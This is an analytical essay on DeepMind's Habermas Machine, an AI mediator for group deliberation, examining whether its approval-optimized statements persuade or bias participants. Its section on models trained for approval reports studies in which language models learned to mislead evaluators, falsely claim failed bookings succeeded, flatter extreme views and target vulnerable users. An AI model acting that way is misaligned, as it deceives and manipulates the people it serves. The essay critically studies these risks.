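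A small change in the distribution can also have a noticeable effect on people. Choosing one of 12 replies allows a shift of at most 2.48 nats, less than the Habermas Machine's limit, yet this kind of selection made the Llama models measurably more persuasive. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because the chatbots made a new choice at every turn, and over an average conversation of seven turns the limits add up to about 17 nats. A mediator that selects one statement and then one revision has far fewer chances to influence its readers.

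### New proposals and bland statements

In the session on compulsory voting, the machine came up with its own proposal for raising turnout without compulsion. According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, four of the five participants finished the session believing that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth, who had stopped taking part by the critique phase, still disagreed.

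Perhaps some of this was persuasion. But suppose a participant had favoured fines only because they wanted more people to vote. A statement proposing another way to raise turnout would suit this person's goals better than one that merely opposed fines, and it would also give them a good reason to change their answer on the original question. Fit and persuasion overlap here, because the text changes the person's position by fitting something they care about more than fines.

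Human mediators also suggest new options, and this is often the most useful thing they do. The concern is that participants who believe a group statement summarizes what the five of them said may mistake the machine's own proposal for something other people wanted. They would then give it extra weight because of support it didn't have.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn of a different danger, that maximizing endorsement in much larger groups might lead the same procedure to produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They point out that the statements were informative in the small groups they studied, and outside judges who compared them with the human mediators' statements agreed. There is little sign that vagueness explains the results so far.

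Blandness could well become a problem with 1,000 people, though. A specific proposal gives each of them something to object to, whereas almost everyone can accept that roads should be safe. If the reward model is biased towards longer texts, the statements might not be short, but a long statement can be just as bland.

Vague statements can mislead people about how much the group agrees, even though they don't in themselves persuade readers to change their views. A member who sees high ratings for a vague statement about road safety might conclude that most of the group shares their opinion on speed limits, and someone in the minority might drop an objection that several others quietly share. Vague wording could therefore eventually change people's positions without arguing for the change.

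### Models trained for approval

Other experiments show that training language models on people's approval can go wrong even in tasks with right answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models to answer questions and write programs, using an imperfect stand-in for correctness as the reward. The models learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

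The researchers also tried rewarding models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. The models were right more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the model had not been trained to explain its answers convincingly. Being right and seeming right were partly separate skills, and the model learned the one that was rewarded.

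*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports more extreme behaviour. A small Llama model was trained on feedback from simulated users in four kinds of conversation. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with the user's view, however extreme. This behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had already been safety-trained.

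The model could also target particular users. In conversations resembling therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that these users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognize them from cues about their background and to give other users normal advice. Adding safety data during training had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety evaluations. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but in some cases it led to subtler manipulation.

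How far this applies to group statements is debatable. Williams and colleagues simulated their users and deliberately made some of them easy to exploit. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of misalignment in models that compete for audiences, cites a growing body of work suggesting that simulated users can be useful for training. Even so, real members of a discussion group are unlikely to reward a mediator for lying to them, at least if they notice.

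The training methods are more alike than one might expect. Williams and colleagues got similar results in preliminary experiments with a variant of expert iteration, in which a model generates many outputs and then trains on the best ones. Bakker and colleagues compare the fine-tuning of their own writer to expert iteration, but they chose the best outputs by quality, as judged by real people. The choice of filter matters because, if they had filtered on agreement, the writer itself would have been learning from texts that changed people's minds.

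### What stronger optimization would change

A developer who wanted higher endorsement could use reinforcement learning, which would repeatedly adjust the writing model to produce drafts that the reward model scores highly. Bakker and colleagues instead selected among finished drafts, because this let them change the welfare function without retraining the writing model. They also cited evidence that selection can work as well as reinforcement learning, or better.

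With reinforcement learning, the limit of ln 16 would no longer apply. If one draft in 1,000 persuades people with a confident but misleading argument, selecting from 16 drafts can raise the share of such drafts to 1.6% at most. Reinforcement learning could raise it to nearly 100% if those drafts get the highest scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but they choose its size, and a weak one would allow much more persuasion than the present system does.

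The writer might also learn whom to persuade. It receives all five opinions, and a statement needs only three votes to beat a rival head-to-head, so the most useful person to win over is often someone in the middle who seems open to changing their mind. Williams and colleagues' model learned to find a few vulnerable users among many, and the writer may well be able to tell from a written opinion how firmly a person holds it.

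Accuracy could suffer too. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues selected replies for belief change, the share of accurate claims by the Llama models fell by 2.22 percentage points. They found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. The Habermas Machine can't check facts, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, so stronger training for endorsement would not discourage false claims that readers found convincing.

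Another change would come from optimizing over a whole session. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses systems whose actions can change how people judge them. In its main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he values the first one a system shows him at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the total over more than two steps, its best policy is to convert him.

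A mediator that learned to maximize endorsement of the final statement would have a similar incentive. It might do better by showing the group an unpopular first statement if reading it made them more willing to accept the second. The current system selects each statement for its own predicted ranking, so it wouldn't choose an unpopular first statement for that purpose. Even in a single round, however, a mediator can gain endorsement by influencing members, because they judge the statement after it has had a chance to change their minds. This would be like asking Bob to rate the first conspiracy theory once he already believed it.

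One possible remedy is to judge statements only by the views that people held beforehand. This would select statement 1 in the two-statement example. But Carroll and colleagues show that scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can cause "reward lock-in". They imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy thought patterns because he approved of them at the start, even if he would later have questioned them. A mediator trained in this way would get no credit for passing on a good argument that changed someone's mind, which is one of the main reasons to deliberate.

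Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when people's preferences can change. All eight either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Rewarding correct answers, as in the question-answering experiment, isn't an option for most questions groups discuss, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, because they have no answer key.

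## How far participants' opinions moved

In the main 2024 experiments, group agreement rose by about 8 percentage points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every five group discussions. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Mediation therefore seems to have contributed to the rise, but the experiments don't show whether the machine's text persuaded people, helped them understand each other or just gave them all the same statement to agree with.

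### The size of the change

Tessler and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with a position statement on each question, such as "Taxes are too high", just before the first discussion and just after the last. Group agreement is the percentage of members who agree with the statement minus the percentage who disagree, or the reverse if more disagree. A 3–2 split gives 20 points, a 4–1 split gives 60 and unanimity gives 100. Neutral members count towards neither side, so a group with three in favour, one against and one undecided scores 40.

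Group agreement rose by 8.6 points in the first of the three main cohorts, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third, and each rise was statistically significant. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort and rose similarly in the other two.

When one person in a 3–2 split joins the majority, the split becomes 4–1 and group agreement rises by 40 points. A rise of 8 points is a fifth of that, or a net one change of sides for every five group discussions (25 participants). The figure is net because someone who joins the majority in one group cancels out someone who leaves it in another. It also includes the groups that were unanimous from the start, about 23%, whose scores couldn't rise. The groups that began with some disagreement must therefore have gained at least 10 points on average, or about one change of sides in every four discussions.

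Many of the people who changed sides may have been lone dissenters. If every newly unanimous group in the first cohort had started with a 4–1 split, those groups would account for 6.3 points (15.8% of groups, times 40 points) of the 8.6-point shift. If the fifth member had been undecided instead, they would account for 3.2 points. A lone dissenter's change of mind is especially hard to interpret, because the person might have been persuaded by a good argument or might have given in just because they were outnumbered.

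Group agreement is also a coarse measure, since it only records which side people are on. Suppose five people rate a position statement at 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1 on a seven-point scale, and later at 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3. They have moved much closer together, but group agreement is still 20. If one of the people at 3 then moves to 5, group agreement rises to 60. So an average rise of 8 points could accompany either quite large or very small changes in how strongly people felt.

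People's answers also vary when nothing has happened to change their minds. In a trial reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans rated a policy twice before discussing it in groups of three. Some of them only watched an unrelated seven-minute video between the two ratings. Of these people, 17.4% changed their rating on a seven-point scale, and 6.4% moved between supporting the policy, opposing it and being neutral.

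By that standard, a net change of 4% is small. But random variation can't easily explain it, because the "before" ratings in the Habermas Machine experiments were presumably about as noisy as the "after" ratings. Noise that is about equal before and after makes people switch sides, but it doesn't make groups more united on average.

### What participants reported

When asked about their own views at the end of each round, participants reported in 30.1% of cases that their view had moved closer to the group opinion, in 60.3% that it had not changed, and in 4.6% that it had moved in some other way. Tessler and colleagues write in their abstract that discussants "often updated their views", which is consistent with these figures if "often" can mean about a third of the time.

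Far more people reported moving than changed sides. Someone who goes from strongly opposing votes at 16 to slightly opposing them has moved closer to a group that favours them, but still counts as an opponent.

Participants also chose the best expression of their current perspective, picking the final group statement in 66.6% of cases and their own original opinion in 33.3%. These choices are mostly not strong evidence that the machine changed people's minds. In at least a quarter of cases, participants must have preferred the group statement while reporting that their view hadn't changed or had moved in a direction other than towards the group. Participants had five minutes to write their original paragraph, whereas the group statement was polished and had gone through a round of critiques, so it may well express an unchanged opinion better than its owner did.

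Self-reports about changes of mind are not very reliable. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people at Lund University in Sweden rate 12 political statements on a tablet. The software secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and an experimenter then went through these and two unaltered answers with the participant. Participants corrected only half of the altered answers. If people can miss the reversal of an answer they gave a few minutes earlier, some of the Habermas Machine's users could have changed their opinions without realizing it, and others could have reported a change that never happened. The ratings before and after the session are better evidence because they don't depend on memory.

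In surveys about the process, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint, and more than half the time they felt they had an impact on the outcome, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues. They also frequently reported learning about the issue and about other people's views. We would expect these reports if opinions converged because people understood each other's reasons. But someone persuaded by a slanted text would probably also report having learned something.

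### The comparison with raw opinions

Participants might have converged just from reading other people's views, which a group statement contains. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who wrote their opinions as usual but then rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement within these groups did not rise. The table compares these groups with the main cohorts, using approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

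| | What members judged | Critiques and revision | Change in group agreement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 | Group statements | Yes | +8.6 | 5 to 12 |
| Cohort 2 | Group statements | Yes | +9.3 | 6 to 12 |
| Cohort 3 | Group statements | Yes | +5.9 | 2 to 10 |
| Opinion exposure | Each other's opinions | No | −0.5 | −3 to 2 |

The control group is large enough to rule out a rise of 8 points, and the difference between reading opinions and reading group statements is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006). This is the best evidence that the mediation had an effect. The passage of time, the effort of writing down an opinion, and being asked the same question twice are unlikely to explain the difference, since all of these were present in the control group too. However, the researchers recruited the control group as a separate cohort, which makes the comparison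 less reliable than if they had randomly assigned people from a single pool.

The bigger problem is that the control group's experience differed from the main cohorts' in several ways at once. Control participants read up to four separate paragraphs, about 260 words in total if they were of average length, while the main cohorts read texts that combined everyone's views. The main cohorts typically rated and ranked about eight such texts per question, many of them probably similar. They also wrote a critique, saw the machine's response to it and chose between two winning statements. They could endorse a text meant to represent the whole group's views, whereas the control group could only agree or disagree with individuals. Any of these differences, or some combination, could have produced the extra convergence.

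The control also wasn't a conversation, because participants couldn't reply to each other. If someone misread a paragraph about voting ages or had a good answer to it, the writer never found out. Yet in the article's summary, Tessler and colleagues write that convergence did not occur when discussants "directly exchanged views, unmediated".

After the two ratings, Li and colleagues' participants discussed their policy in a live text chat with no AI mediator, and then rated it again. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by an average of 0.37 of a point among those who had watched the video, 0.45 among those who had spent the same seven minutes answering written questions about their view, and 0.56 among those who had reflected with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and ask questions, and it took no part in the discussion.

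These figures aren't comparable with the 8 points, because they measure distance on a seven-point scale, while the 8 points measure which side people are on. The trial also had no arm without a discussion. Still, it is evidence that people can converge without a mediator's text if they can talk. The Habermas Machine did better than silent reading, but nobody has shown that it does better than a conversation.

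### Explanations that remain

At least four explanations for the extra convergence remain after the comparison with raw opinions. The wording of the group statement might have moved people. They might have adjusted their positions to be consistent with having endorsed it. They might have guessed that the study was looking for agreement. Or the statement might have made other people's reasons easier to take in than separate paragraphs did. Any of the four would produce the result the researchers saw, since each depends on members reading a common text or on a procedure aimed at agreement.

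The wording of a short AI-written text can influence opinions. In a preregistered experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasized benefits, some had one that emphasized harms, and others had none. Compared with the attitudes of people who saw no summary, those of people who read either summary moved towards its stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Because the two versions moved attitudes in opposite directions, the stance of the text must have mattered, not just the presence of a summary.

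The summaries had weaker effects on support for policies, which is closer to what the Habermas Machine's users rated. Summaries about harms changed support by 0.23 of a standard deviation, while those about benefits had no detectable effect. The summaries were also one-sided by design, unlike a statement written to win the support of five people. But readers who trusted AI more were generally easier to influence, and participants who believe that a neutral algorithm has combined their views may have good reason to trust it.

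People's wish to be consistent could shift their opinions even if the text had no persuasive force. Strandberg and colleagues asked half of their participants only to confirm their answers, including the ones the researchers had altered, and asked the rest to explain their reasons as well. Both groups rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. Their attitudes had shifted toward the altered answers, and considerably more among those who had explained their reasons. Without being offered an argument, they had apparently come to hold a view by believing that they already held it and finding reasons for it. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

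Choosing something may have a similar effect. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* reports an experiment in which people picked a political candidate on trivial grounds and later learned the candidate's randomly assigned opinion on a controversial issue. Median agreement with the right-wing opinion was 56 among people whose candidate held it and 39 among people whose candidate held the left-wing one. Among Democrats, though, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

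A participant who ranks a group statement first might start to think of its position as their own, to stay consistent with that choice. This would also explain why the control group didn't converge. Two people who endorse the same group statement would move closer together by staying consistent with it, but if one member of the control group agrees with a paragraph in favour of votes at 16 and another agrees with a paragraph against, staying consistent would keep them apart.

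It is hard to say how much this contributes. Nobody falsified the answers of the Habermas Machine's users, and the critique stage asked them to put any objections into words, which might have strengthened their original views by the same mechanism. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used altered answers in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions, contrary to earlier results from Sweden. People were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't detected the alteration. Voting intentions are probably firmer than opinions on a single policy, so this result limits the consistency explanation more than it refutes it.

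Participants' guesses about the purpose of the study seem less likely to explain the results. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence on participants who change their behaviour to confirm what they think the researchers want, and conclude that the potential impact is limited. The earlier *Demand effects in survey experiments* looks for such behaviour in replications of five political science designs with over 12,000 participants, and argues that several features of online survey experiments protect against it.

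The purpose of the Habermas Machine study was unusually easy to guess. The researchers asked participants at the end of every round whether their view had moved closer to the group's, and asked for their final positions only after three rounds. Participants who had just reported moving closer may have felt that their final position should match. Even a weak effect could matter, because the total change was one person in 25.

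The remaining explanation is the most favourable to the developers. Reading four strangers' paragraphs and working out how their arguments relate takes effort, and a clear group statement reduces that effort. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recalled and learned more from summaries than from full texts. If the machine only made the members' own reasons easier to understand, much of the movement would be genuine convergence, and raw opinions would have failed to produce it because they are tiring to read.

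In practice, this is hard to separate from an effect of wording. If the AI leaves out some reasons because doing so wins more approval, readers will understand the remaining reasons better but still be steered towards one side.

### Endorsement and other members' influence

The movement seems to be connected to the statement itself. Tessler and colleagues estimated how strongly each participant's final position depended on the other members' initial positions. They found that this influence was greater for participants who endorsed the final group statement more strongly, and the pattern was similar in all three cohorts. The researchers take this to suggest that finding a good statement of common ground allowed people to change their perspective.

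That may be right, but people who endorsed the statement might have changed their minds before they read it. Suppose someone mildly opposes votes at 16 in a group where everyone else is in favour. While writing their paragraph, they find their arguments weaker than they expected and come to support the change. They then read a statement supporting votes at 16, endorse it strongly and finish with a position close to everyone else's. Their answers fit the pattern, even though the statement had no effect on them.

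Personality could produce the same pattern, because people who are more open to other views might both endorse group statements more readily and take more account of what the group thinks. Also, the statement combines the other members' opinions, so anyone who ends up agreeing with those members will probably agree with the statement.

The finding makes it less plausible that participants moved towards the group only to please the researchers, because their movement would then have less reason to depend on how much they liked the particular statement. But a persuasive text, a wish to be consistent and a helpful summary would all produce a stronger effect in people who endorsed the statement. To find out whether better statements cause more convergence, researchers would have to vary the statements at random, for example by giving some groups the winner of the simulated election and others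 a randomly chosen draft.

### When a person wrote the winning statement

In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence of views in the rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's. They suggest that convergence may come from caucus mediation itself rather than from anything distinctive about the AI.

If an amateur mediator can produce the same change in a few minutes, the effect doesn't require a reward model or a simulated election, and there is little reason to attribute it to the machine's optimization.

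The human mediators were also trying to win approval, with a bonus at stake, so they may have chosen wording that participants would like, much as the machine's selection step does. The result is therefore evidence that AI is not especially persuasive, but the human and AI statements may both have persuaded participants.

The human-mediator experiment also helps explain the role of one difference between the main cohorts and the control group, because it had no critique stage. If views still converged, people don't need to criticize a statement and see it revised to move closer together. The common text and the act of judging it are then more likely causes.

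Both conclusions are tentative, because participants in those rounds had also read the machine's statement. They preferred the human one, but the machine's may also have influenced them, especially if the two said much the same thing. The rounds that human mediators won are also not a random sample. The mediators might have won more often when the members' views were easy to reconcile, in which case almost any sensible statement would have brought the group together. An experiment in which some groups saw only human statements and others saw only the machine's would avoid both problems.

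### Missing comparisons

Two further control groups would best help explain the 8 points. One would read a neutral summary of its members' opinions, about as long as a group statement but not selected for endorsement. A language model could write the summary from the same paragraphs, with instructions to cover each person's reasons in proportion and avoid the word "we". If these groups converged as much as the main cohorts did, the benefit would come from reading an easy summary, and selecting for approval would add nothing. If they converged less, something about the chosen statements besides the information in them would also be moving people.

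The other control group would read a statement that the machine had built from a different group's opinions on the same question. Its members would rate, critique and endorse an equally polished text in the same way. If they converged as much as people who read statements based on their own group's opinions, that would suggest that the machine draws people towards whatever its text says, and that their own opinions hardly matter. If they didn't converge, that would be good evidence that the machine works by conveying what people in the group think.

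Even this test could be hard to interpret, because people across the United Kingdom tend to give similar reasons for and against a policy, so a stranger's statement would contain some of the arguments that the group's own members had made. To learn whether the source of the reasons matters, researchers would need to compare statements that closely match the group's opinions with statements that don't. They would also have to let participants believe that the statement they read described their own group, and explain the deception afterwards.

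The 2022 test that left out some members' opinions came close to this, but the researchers did not ask those members for their positions again afterwards.

The 2024 results also do not show how long the changes last. The procedure ends with the second set of position ratings and a closing questionnaire. The virtual citizens' assembly repeated this procedure in three weekly sessions, with new questions each time. Asking returning participants about the previous week's questions would have been an easy way to find out whether their views had changed since.

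The existing public data may contain a little evidence about this. Participants gave all their final ratings after the third discussion, about half an hour after finishing the first question and almost immediately after finishing the third. If group agreement rose less on the first question than on the third, the effect might already have begun to fade. Even a lasting change would not prove that good reasons had moved people, since the shifts that Strandberg and colleagues produced with false answers were still there a week later.

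## Whether the majority or the model sets the direction

After a session with the Habermas Machine, groups tended to move towards the view most members already held. In a virtual citizens' assembly, however, support also rose for two positions that fewer than half of the participants had favoured at the start, which majority influence can't easily explain. DeepMind's researchers found no sign that the model's own leanings caused these shifts, but their tests could easily have missed such an effect.

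### Drift towards the majority

About 77% of the rounds in the main experiments (803 of 1,047) began with some disagreement. Tessler and colleagues report that the initial majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. Minorities gained support fairly often, so the machine can't simply have written statements favouring the majority in every group. Overall, though, position ratings moved towards the majority's side.

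Majorities grew more often than minorities even though chance alone would favour the minority, so the pull towards the majority was probably stronger than the small difference in raw percentages suggests. In a 4–1 split, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it. If each of them had a 10% chance of switching sides at random, the majority would lose 0.4 members on average and gain 0.1.

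The group statements may have sided with the majority. To check this, the researchers needed to measure a text's position on a question.

### Placing texts on an axis

They used a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. For each question they embedded a sentence that agrees, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and one that disagrees. The line between these two points is the position axis. They then projected every opinion and group statement onto that line, which means finding the point on it nearest to the text. If *a* is the embedding of the agreeing sentence, *n* that of the disagreeing sentence and *x* that of the text, one can write the text's score as

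$$s(x) = \frac{(x-n)\cdot(a-n)}{\lVert a-n \rVert^2}$$

On this scale, the disagreeing sentence scores 0 and the agreeing one scores 1. The scores of participants' written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions they gave on the rating scale, so they accounted for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. That's respectable for such a simple method, but the score of any single text could be quite inaccurate.

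By this measure, 96% of group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions. An opinion from a sixth person drawn from the same population would have fallen outside the range of the other five a third of the time, since any of the six is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. The statements were therefore more moderate than another participant's opinion would have been. But a divided group has a wide range, so a statement within it can still badly misrepresent the group. An example is a statement at 0.8 when four members score between 0.1 and 0.4 and the fifth scores 0.9.

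The researchers also modelled each statement's score as a weighted average of the members' scores, then added up the minority members' weights. In the initial statements the minority's weight was 0.29, matching its average share of the group (29%). In the revised statements it rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

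People drifted towards the majority even though the statements gave minorities slightly more than their share, and these findings are compatible. Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 and the minority's average 0.2. A weight of 0.29 for the minority puts the statement at 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.58. Both are on the majority's side of the midpoint. If everyone came to agree with the revised statement, the majority's members would soften their views a little and the minority's members would change sides. In this example, the minority would need a weight of 0.5 for the statement to fall at the midpoint.

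A statement that represents everyone in proportion can thus enlarge the majority even if the model is unbiased. Whether this is fair depends on what the readers know. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that people might present a consensus statement as a unanimous view. A member of the minority who reads "We believe" cannot tell whether "we" means three people or all four of the others.

### The citizens' assembly

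The majority explanation fits the results of the virtual citizens' assembly less well. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such events, selected 200 people to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Unlike an ordinary citizens' assembly, this one had no expert witnesses. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether they moved in the same direction.

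Exploratory analyses showed some evidence of a common shift on five questions. The last column of the table shows what support would have been if everyone had joined the initial majority in their own group, calculated assuming random groups of five in which everyone takes a side.

| Position | Support before | Support after | If everyone joined their group's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | 68% |
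| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | 30% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | 35% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | 92% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | 90% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum (*P* < 0.001 for the change in ratings) and weaker for the other three (*P* < 0.05). Across nine questions, chance alone would produce about half a false positive on average at the weaker threshold, so one of those three might be a fluke. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

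Conformity within groups could explain the results on the minimum wage and net zero, but it explains the asylum result less easily. When 39% of people support a position, a random group of five has a majority in favour only about 30% of the time, so conformity should have reduced support. The same is true of national pride. However, this calculation ignores people who were neutral. If more than 22% of participants had started out neutral on asylum, supporters would have outnumbered opponents, and conformity could have increased support.

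Tessler and colleagues read the shifts as possible support for Habermas's idea that people who debate freely will tend to arrive at a common stance. They could be right, since the arguments for making asylum easier may be better than most people realize, and participants in many groups may have found them convincing. But the groups never met. They shared a country, the wording of the questions and the machine, and any of these could have moved them all the same way.

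All five shifts in the table were towards agreeing with the proposal. If the directions were random, all five would match about 6% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but could be luck. A model that tends to write approvingly of whatever a question proposes would produce this pattern. A simple left-wing bias doesn't fit the table very well, because support for encouraging national pride rose by as much as support for reducing prison numbers.

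### Two tests for bias

To test for this kind of bias in the assembly, the researchers gave each group's discussion an "agree bias" score, the proportion of its statements on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, and checked whether a higher score predicted a greater shift towards agreement. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (*b* = 0.11, *P* = 0.152). They had also tested whether groups in the main experiments that saw more statements on the majority's side of the median moved further towards the majority, and found no significant relationship (*b* = 0.058, *P* = 0.37).

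Tessler and colleagues use the assembly result to argue against the claim that bias in the language model drove the shifts, and they write in their summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". That statement is too strong, because an estimate of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.25. If the coefficient is in the units of the raw scores, a group whose statements all leaned towards agreement could have moved up to 25 percentage points further than a group whose statements all leaned the other way. The largest shifts in the assembly were 15 points, so the test can't rule out an effect as large as the shifts themselves.

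*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more informative null result than DeepMind's. It measured how far conversations with a language model moved people towards the model's own political position. The model was clearly persuasive when the researchers told it to argue for a side. When it just provided information, they found no effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter. DeepMind's researchers could have set such a threshold, but they report only that the relationships were not significant.

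The assembly test also compares more biased statements with less biased ones, so it would tend to miss a constant bias, which is the kind that would make separate groups move in the same direction. Suppose every statement about prisons leaned equally towards reducing prisoner numbers and moved every group by 10 points. The groups would all have the same bias score and the same shift, so there would be no correlation within that question. Only comparisons between questions could reveal the bias, and there were only nine questions.

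Noise in the scores makes the problem worse, because random error in a predictor pushes its estimated effect towards zero. If half of the variation in the bias scores were noise, the estimated effect would be about half the true one. The scores also record only which side of the median a statement is on, so a statement just past the median counts as much as one at the far end.

The researchers also did not assign the bias at random. In a group with four firm opponents of a policy and one passionate supporter, the supporter's paragraph may make the statement more supportive than the group's median view, but the opponents probably won't change their minds. Such groups would have high bias scores but little change in opinion, which could hide a real effect in other groups. To settle the question, researchers would have to build mediators with different biases and randomly assign groups to them.

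Even a perfect experiment with these scores would miss some kinds of influence, because a single axis can't capture framing. One statement might support reducing the prison population because prisons are expensive, and another because most prisoners could be rehabilitated. Both could score 0.7, although they may persuade different people and lead to different policies. A statement could also score exactly at the midpoint while giving the majority's best argument and the minority's worst. In the session on compulsory voting, the machine proposed its own ways of raising turnout, which have no obvious place on an axis from "yes" to "no".

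A related problem is that common ground often brings ideas together in new ways that go beyond combining the original opinions, which is why Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the embedding measure "imperfect". Research on AI systems as group members suggests that this matters. In experiments on how groups settle on shared expressions, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that groups with a high proportion of AI agents converged strongly, but on more abstract and less informative expressions. An agree–disagree scale wouldn't detect that kind of change.

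For the main experiments, Tessler and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their null result. They say it implies that people moved towards the majority because of what the group statements contained, not because they had seen that side's view more often. The test doesn't establish this, since people may also move because they realize they are outnumbered. But if the conclusion is correct, it hardly counts against persuasion, because people who are persuaded by a text are normally moved by its contents.

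### Leans in other language models

There is direct evidence that language models slant people's opinions when rewriting them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models from five families draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original's voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with embedding-based classifiers and compared the posts before and after.

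When one of Google's Gemma models improved posts, it shifted their stance towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them the other way. Results for the other models were broadly similar, though the shift was not significant on a few topics. The same tendency to approve could have produced the pattern in the citizens' assembly, but this is only a possibility, because Chinchilla, the model used there, is older and DeepMind had fine-tuned it for a different task.

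Because the models have similar biases, combining several of them is unlikely to remove the bias. Asking a model for its opinion isn't a reliable way to detect its bias either. The opinions that models expressed directly correlated only moderately with the bias they introduced (*r* = 0.41). For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism but edited posts against it. An auditor would need to compare a mediator's statements with the opinions that went into them.

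In the Habermas Machine, this kind of lean would enter when the model drafts the statements, and the simulated election couldn't remove a lean that all the drafts shared.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people keep talking through a biased system. In their model each person holds on to their original opinion with weight λ and otherwise adopts the average of the opinions they see from others, which the AI has already edited. In the simplest version, an opinion *x* becomes *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν after editing, so the AI pulls everything part of the way towards its own neutral point ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion ends up shifted by

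$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times (1-m)(\nu - \bar{x}_0)$$

where *x̄*₀ is the average original opinion. The second factor is the bias from a single round of editing. Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, the AI's neutral point is 0.7, and each edit moves a text a tenth of the way there (*m* = 0.9). A single edit shifts the average by 0.03. With λ = 0.3, the first factor is about 1.9, so the long-run shift is nearly 0.06. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the bias from a single edit.

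The amplification comes from simulated people reacting to edited opinions over and over, and no human participants were involved. Bias has little chance to build up when a group reads only a first statement and one revision. It could build up more in the scheme that Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest for large populations, in which the machine finds common ground within tables of ten people, then among ten tables, then among ten clusters of tables. If each stage pulled the text a tenth of the way towards the model's neutral point, three stages would pull it 27% of the way.

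An operator can also bias the model, perhaps by accident. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature of the social network X that uses its chatbot, Grok, to add context to users' posts. They used the feature's published instructions to generate context for 78 posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post's stance and 4% opposed it.

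They traced the difference to one of four guidelines, which told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, neither Grok's tendency to support pro-life posts nor its tendency to oppose pro-choice ones was statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Someone who prompts an ordinary chatbot to act as a mediator could include a harmless-looking sentence that biases it on a topic they never thought about.

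### Minority opinions in large groups

The Habermas Machine's good record with minorities comes from groups of five, where a lone dissenter writes a fifth of the text the model reads. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* examined summaries of 1,000 opinions at a time, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented participants less well if they had said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between them and everyone else was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on the more open question about AI.

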